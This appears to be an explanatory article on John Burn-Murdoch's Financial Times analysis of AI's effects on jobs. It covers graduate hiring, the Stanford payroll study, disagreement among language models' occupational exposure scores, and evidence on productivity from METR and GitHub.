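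If AI were the main cause, the falls should be steepest in the work it does best. British graduate openings had fallen by 75 per cent in banking and 65 per cent in software development, which fits. But they had also fallen by 77 per cent in human resources and 55 per cent in civil engineering, where AI seemed less of a threat. Nakkan (2025) also reports a 54 per cent fall in accounting in *Will AI take your graduate job?*, an article for the Intergenerational Foundation, and says that the sector figures compare June 2019 with June 2025. They therefore include the effects of the pandemic and cannot show how much of each fall came after ChatGPT.

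The journalists also checked the idea against research by the jobs site Indeed, which showed only a weak link between how often an occupation's job advertisements mentioned AI and how far its vacancies had fallen. They then looked at American official statistics, which showed no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its loss of young workers. They concluded that the evidence for an AI effect was tentative.

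They also offered other explanations. Fairfull (2025), in *The impact of AI on entry-level jobs*, lists Britain's stagnant economy, the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, and increases in the minimum wage and in National Insurance, a tax that employers pay on wages. Another explanation was hype, since a firm may hold back on hiring because it expects AI to do the work later. AI would then reduce graduate jobs before it could do them, and comparing its abilities across occupations might not show this.

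The official statistics were the weakest part of the case against an AI effect. They came from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 American households a month. That is plenty for estimating a national unemployment rate, but in the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that the survey included only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. Estimates for single occupations often jumped by 20 per cent or more from one month to the next, which could easily have hidden a real fall in young workers' jobs.

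### The Stanford payroll study

The three Stanford economists published their first results in August 2025, a month after the FT's article. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The records covered at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and tracked employment in each group.

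In the August 2026 version, with data up to June, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 11 per cent lower than in November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and about 10 per cent higher in the other three. The exposed occupations had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others, a shortfall of 19 per cent. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

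Earlier versions put the shortfall at 13 per cent and then 16 per cent, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. On the current measure, the shortfall was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown more slowly than the three headline figures suggest.

Companies were hiring fewer young people, but there was no sign that they were dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them. Young people's employment did not show the same fall in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work.

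These results suggest that experience protected employees, although a strong record did not protect freelancers on Upwork. Burn-Murdoch was therefore right to warn in his 2023 column against generalising from freelancers. The consulting experiment had suggested that AI would help weaker workers catch up, but it could not show whether employers would keep hiring beginners once AI could do some of their work.

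The economists say they have not shown that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and young graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 per cent to 9 per cent. But they say AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

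Timing is another difficulty. The Economist reports that Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT, and fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones. The payroll data also show exposed occupations losing ground from mid-2020, after a boom early in the pandemic. But by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their 2018 and 2019 position, and they have since dropped about 17 points below it, which the end of the boom does not explain.

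The size of the effect outside ADP's clients is uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services and disagreed most on education, health and public administration. One of the within-firm estimates for the most exposed group also weakened, from about 11 per cent to about 5, after the economists improved their data and extended the period, and it is no longer statistically significant.

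The FT's journalists were right in July 2025 that nobody could separate AI's effect on graduate hiring from everything else that was depressing it. Their finding of no clear link between exposure to AI and young workers' jobs has held up less well, at least for office work in the US. Evidence from job advertisements has moved in the same direction. In a later analysis, *AI and young graduates*, Allas found the biggest falls in fields such as legal work, media and marketing, in roles that are both exposed to AI and common first jobs for graduates. Allas called the pattern more worrying than it had looked a year before. But most young American graduates still work in occupations that are growing strongly, according to EPI's *Class of 2026*.

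## The AI Shift newsletter and his view of AI at work, since October 2025

The AI Shift began in October 2025 and goes out to premium subscribers on Thursdays. Roush (2025), in *FT is launching an AI newsletter*, reported the launch on Thursday 23 October. In the announcement carried by InPublishing, Burn-Murdoch said that people on both sides were making strong claims about AI and jobs, and that he wanted to guide readers to "the signal amongst the noise". O'Connor, with whom he had won the Orwell Prize, hoped readers would also tell the two of them how AI was changing their professions.

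The newsletter is a written conversation. One author sets out a new study or some reporting and ends with a question, and the other answers, sometimes disagreeing. Unlike in Burn-Murdoch's column, O'Connor can object to his arguments in the same issue, and readers can see whether he has an answer.

By early June 2026 the FT was advertising the newsletter as "award-winning", most likely a reference to prizes from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. GXpress' *AI drives revenue, growth and value for Europe's winners* (2026) reported on 5 May that The AI Shift had won best national newsletter in the association's European awards. The jury called its conversational tone unusual for a newsletter but thought it suited readers, and the entry described it as the FT's fastest-growing premium newsletter. It then won the worldwide prize in Marseille, according to InPublishing's *Digital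 Media Awards 2026* (2026). The Publisher Newsletter Awards' *Winners 2026* (2026) also names it newsletter of the year, but the organisers' *2026 shortlist* dates that ceremony to 8 July, a month after the FT used the phrase.

### Tasks and jobs

Burn-Murdoch set out his general position in *What the AI 'jobpocalypse' narrative misses*, a Data Points column published in the Financial Times in late April 2026. He argued that knowing whether AI can do a task is a useful start but not much help in predicting what will happen to employment, and he used the spread of software and the internet to show why.

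How new tools affect employment depends largely on demand. The number of workers an occupation needs is roughly the amount of work customers want divided by the amount each worker can do. If new tools let each web developer produce twice as much and customers want three times as much, employment rises by half. If customers want only 20 per cent more, it falls by 40 per cent. Burn-Murdoch wrote that demand for web development had grown faster than output per worker since the 1990s, as it had, less dramatically, for accountancy and architecture. In manufacturing, demand had grown more slowly than output per worker because, as the economist James Bessen has shown, people already have most of the manufactured goods they want.

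Regulation can also protect a job. AI systems now often outperform radiologists, he wrote, but rules and insurance in effect forbid fully automated radiology, and he thought something similar might protect lawyers. A tool can also help one occupation while harming a related one. Spreadsheets destroyed many bookkeepers' and accounting clerks' jobs in the 1980s, while the number of accountants and financial analysts grew. If AI similarly lets well-paid people automate their lower-paid colleagues' work, the common belief that it most threatens the highest paid "may be back to front".

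Recent American figures give this suggestion some support. Levanon compared two widely used rankings of exposure to AI with federal employment data for 2025, published in May 2026. Clerical and sales occupations had shrunk sharply while much professional and managerial work had grown faster, although many professional jobs ranked at least as high for exposure as clerical ones. One of the rankings had a modest positive correlation (0.28) with job growth.

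Burn-Murdoch ended his column by saying that the occupations most exposed to AI were as likely to have grown as to have shrunk. AI could still have had an effect, since an occupation can grow more slowly than it would have without AI, or grow overall while hiring fewer beginners. His historical comparison is also limited, because when spreadsheets made analysis cheaper, people had to do the additional analysis that companies then wanted. If AI can do most of the additional work itself, higher demand will create fewer jobs than it did in the past.

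He is not sceptical about every occupation. In early June he and O'Connor wrote *How AI has de-skilled translation* for the Financial Times. O'Connor had interviewed freelancers whose agencies now send them machine translations to correct, for much less money. One agency had cut a subtitle translator's rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. Burn-Murdoch found a similar decline in American employment data. Growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, as Google Translate became popular, and their share of all jobs has since fallen almost 20 per cent below its peak. Their typical pay is now consistently below the economy-wide average. Some of the fall in numbers came before ChatGPT, so language models can explain only part of it.

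He concluded that it matters greatly which part of a job AI takes over. Software developers still do the problem-solving but no longer have to do the routine typing of code. For translators, AI has taken over the problem-solving, the part many of them enjoyed, and left them with the checking. He did not know whether translators were a special case or an early example of what would happen to other knowledge workers.

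### Who scores the jobs

Most studies of AI and employment rely on exposure scores, and the most widely used set comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by a team led from OpenAI. The team scored each task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it to do so, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores. For example, an occupation with 20 tasks, of which six score 1 and four score 0.5, gets (6 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.4.

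*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the scores estimate, task by task, what a language model of early 2023 could speed up in American occupations. A score of 0.4 does not mean that 40 per cent of the jobs will disappear. The OpenAI team discussed these limits, but people who cite the scores often leave them out.

In late May 2026, in the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, Burn-Murdoch noted that GPT-4 had done the scoring, a detail given in the footnotes. He did not mention that people had scored the tasks too. Across 750 occupations, the human raters' average was 0.29 and GPT-4's was 0.33. When the team gave GPT-4 a slightly different prompt, its average fell to 0.26, a larger change than the original gap between GPT-4 and the human raters.

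His subject was a new study, *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), by the Northwestern University economist Michelle Yin and two colleagues, Vu and Persico. The study gave the same tasks and scoring rules to three newer models and compared the results with GPT-4's. Burn-Murdoch reported that the models disagreed widely over the study's 705 occupations. GPT-4 had rated economists as 10 per cent exposed, whereas GPT-5 put them at just over 50 per cent and Anthropic's Claude at 80 per cent.

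He also wrote that the share of jobs at risk ran from less than 15 per cent, according to Google's Gemini, to 50 per cent, according to Claude. This seems to be a mistake, because Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* explains that 14 to 51 per cent is the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. The economists report a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure, which matches 51 divided by 14. The share of occupations at high risk varied even more, from 3 to 51 per cent. Burn-Murdoch may have followed Yin herself, who called 14 to 51 per cent a share of occupations in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), published the same week.

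The choice of model also affects conclusions about employment. Burn-Murdoch wrote that the original scores showed AI having a weak negative effect on jobs, while Gemini's showed a weak positive one. In the economists' comparison of American counties, the negative result was statistically significant but the positive one was not, so Gemini's scores suggest no clear effect rather than job growth. In their analysis of individual workers, changing the model changed the size of the estimate by a factor of up to 2.4.

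O'Connor asked whether the newer models gave higher scores because AI had improved, in which case the scores might be useful information. Burn-Murdoch said this was probably part of the reason. But he noted that the scores from GPT-4, the oldest model, came closest to how people actually used AI at work, though the newer scores might fit future use better. He also thought the models were interpreting the question differently. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, on the grounds that AI could do much of the work of managing people, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores.

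Like Yin, he suggests repeating each analysis with several models' scores and trusting the findings on which they agree. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) applies this idea to Britain, with nine models rating 44 tasks in each of 25 groups of occupations. Models do not always disagree as much as Yin's did. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used different scoring rules and three more recent models, from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer of GLM, and their average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. Clearer rules may therefore remove some of the disagreement. Agreement would not show that the scores were right, because models trained on similar text could share the same error.

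Measures based on records of what people do with AI have a similar problem. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that switching from one AI platform's records to another's changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9, partly because the platforms attract people from different occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, avoided this problem by surveying a representative sample of American workers. Exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the differences in AI use between occupations. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did them used AI.

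### What AI adds to his own work

Burn-Murdoch wrote about productivity in mid-May 2026, in the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*. He began with METR's 2025 experiment, in which software developers thought AI was making them about 20 per cent faster when it was making them about 20 per cent slower. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, gives the measured slowdown as 19 per cent and explains that METR could not repeat the test with later tools because too many developers refused to work without AI to form a reliable comparison group. In February, METR (2026) proposed shorter experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and better-designed questionnaires.

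METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked about the value of their work as well as its speed, because the two can differ. Using AI to build an interactive dashboard may save a week, but that is worth little if nobody needed the dashboard. The typical respondent reported working about three times as fast but producing only about twice as much value. The figure for value was lower, at 1.6 times, when METR asked what fraction of it people could still produce without AI.

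Burn-Murdoch treated these numbers as upper limits because people tend to overestimate their gains and coding suits AI better than most work does. The sample is also a reason for caution, since Angels Den reports that only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did were probably unusually interested in AI.

He then answered two of the questions himself. He guessed that without AI he could produce roughly 80 per cent of the value he currently delivers, which means that AI multiplies the value of his work by 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). He also estimated that a month's work would take an extra week without AI, which gives about the same figure. But he considered only three of those five days essential to the quality of his work, and had spent the other two on extras that readers might not have missed. In a month of 20 working days, counting only those three lowers the multiple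 to 1.15 (23 ÷ 20).

His estimate is one person's guess. He kept it low because he thought a column's value depended only modestly on how much data analysis went into it. Timing, relevance, a good argument and clear charts also mattered, and AI helped less with some of these. He suspected that his editors and readers valued the articles he had written without AI as highly as those he wrote with it.

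O'Connor objected that individual productivity is not a very meaningful measure inside a company, because people depend on one another's work. She cited a report by Faros, a software development platform, based on activity records from 22,000 developers. They were producing more code and starting more projects, but the code spent longer in review and testing. More faults reached customers, and incidents had tripled compared with a baseline of low AI use. A tool that helps one person can therefore leave the company no better off, or worse off.

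Her objection applies less to Burn-Murdoch's estimate than to the software engineers' answers, since a columnist does much of the work alone. But he had asked a similar question about who decides what a piece of work is worth, and he wanted surveys of managers and, where possible, customers.

### From written code to released software

Three weeks later he devoted a Financial Times column, *How much value is AI really creating?*, to a study that measured what O'Connor had described. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared their output before and after they adopted AI tools, at each stage from writing code to releasing a finished product.

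According to Burn-Murdoch, the developers created or edited almost 300 per cent more files and submitted about 150 per cent more pieces of work for review, but released only about 30 per cent more software. Quartz (2026) reported different figures from the same study, with 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases. The two reports probably used different estimates, but in both, releases rose much less than the amount of coding.

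Suppose, for example, that a software release takes 100 hours, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent planning, reviewing and testing it. If AI makes writing the code four times as fast, that part takes 7.5 hours and the whole release takes 77.5. The team can then finish only 29 per cent more releases in the same time.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace the human part of the work, is 0.25. This means that if AI became 10 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, companies would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5 per cent. AI and human effort are strong complements, so cheaper AI is of limited use to a company whose reviewers are already busy.

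Burn-Murdoch thought that both enthusiasts and sceptics could claim support from the study. He wrote that much company spending on AI was inefficient, citing Uber, which had used up its 2026 AI budget in one quarter. But he expected the gains to grow as companies reorganised. When factories first replaced their steam engines with large electric motors, they changed nothing else and gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after engineers had given individual workstations their own motors. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer recommends a similar reorganisation for software, with smaller teams and more people on the later stages, such as releasing and maintaining products.

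As early evidence of the change, Burn-Murdoch pointed to Anthropic and OpenAI, companies built around AI whose usage, revenue and productivity were growing very fast. Their revenue is poor evidence for his argument, because it includes other companies' inefficient spending on AI. Data on their own work are more relevant. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If he is right, a company organised around AI gains far more than 30 per cent, though still much less than the eightfold rise in its code.

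The study also found a problem that reorganising companies would not solve. The number of new apps had risen in four app marketplaces, but people's total use of apps had not. In April, Burn-Murdoch had attributed the growth in developers' jobs to demand for software growing faster than productivity. If customers do not want the extra apps, faster reviews will only produce more unused software. This might change if AI leads to better or quite different products, but the electricity comparison does not show that it will.

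### Entry-level jobs

Burn-Murdoch has remained cautious about blaming AI for the shortage of entry-level jobs, as the FT's July 2025 analysis was. In the Hidden Forces podcast episode *Who Wins and Who Loses in the AI Economy*, he and the host, Demetri Kofinas, discussed why it matters that entry-level hiring began to fall before large language models arrived. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar argument about exposed occupations in general.

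In the newsletter on exposure scores, he mentioned a new paper which had found that remote work might explain the decline in entry-level hiring better than AI did. He reported the paper's explanation that other studies had not found this partly because they relied on someone's judgement of which jobs people could do from home. The new paper instead counted job advertisements that actually offered remote or hybrid work. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that their payroll results held when they left out occupations suited to remote work, and when they left out technology companies. The first check depends on the accuracy of its list of remote occupations. Yin's criticism is also relevant to their study, because it depends on exposure scores.

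It is less relevant to a June 2026 study of software jobs, because the study's main comparison did not need an AI model to rate anything. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) used a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the US to compare advertisements for developers that asked for up to three years' experience with those that asked for four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior vacancies fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to senior ones. Junior workers in other computing occupations fared better, and the study found no such effect in mechanical engineering.

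Readers had objected to Burn-Murdoch's 2025 column, arguing that software companies were correcting for having hired too many people in the pandemic. This comparison partly answers that objection, because a correction that affected junior and senior developers equally would not change the ratio between them. But companies often cut junior hiring first in a downturn, and Westby and colleagues cite earlier research showing that employers ask for more experience when jobs are scarce. The timing is also hard to explain only by what AI could do, since the ratio began to change almost immediately after ChatGPT appeared, before most companies could have reorganised their work around it. Some may have acted on what they expected AI to do, and others may simply have been cutting costs.

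The study's other main finding was that employers asked for more experience in the junior jobs that remained, under the same job titles, and wanted problem-solving, communication and attention to detail more often than specialist AI skills. A count of developers' jobs would miss this, because a company can keep the same number of posts while making them harder for a new graduate to get. Burn-Murdoch described a similar risk when he compared developers and translators. He wrote that experienced developers may be glad to hand over routine coding, but that it made up a large part of the work beginners used to do.
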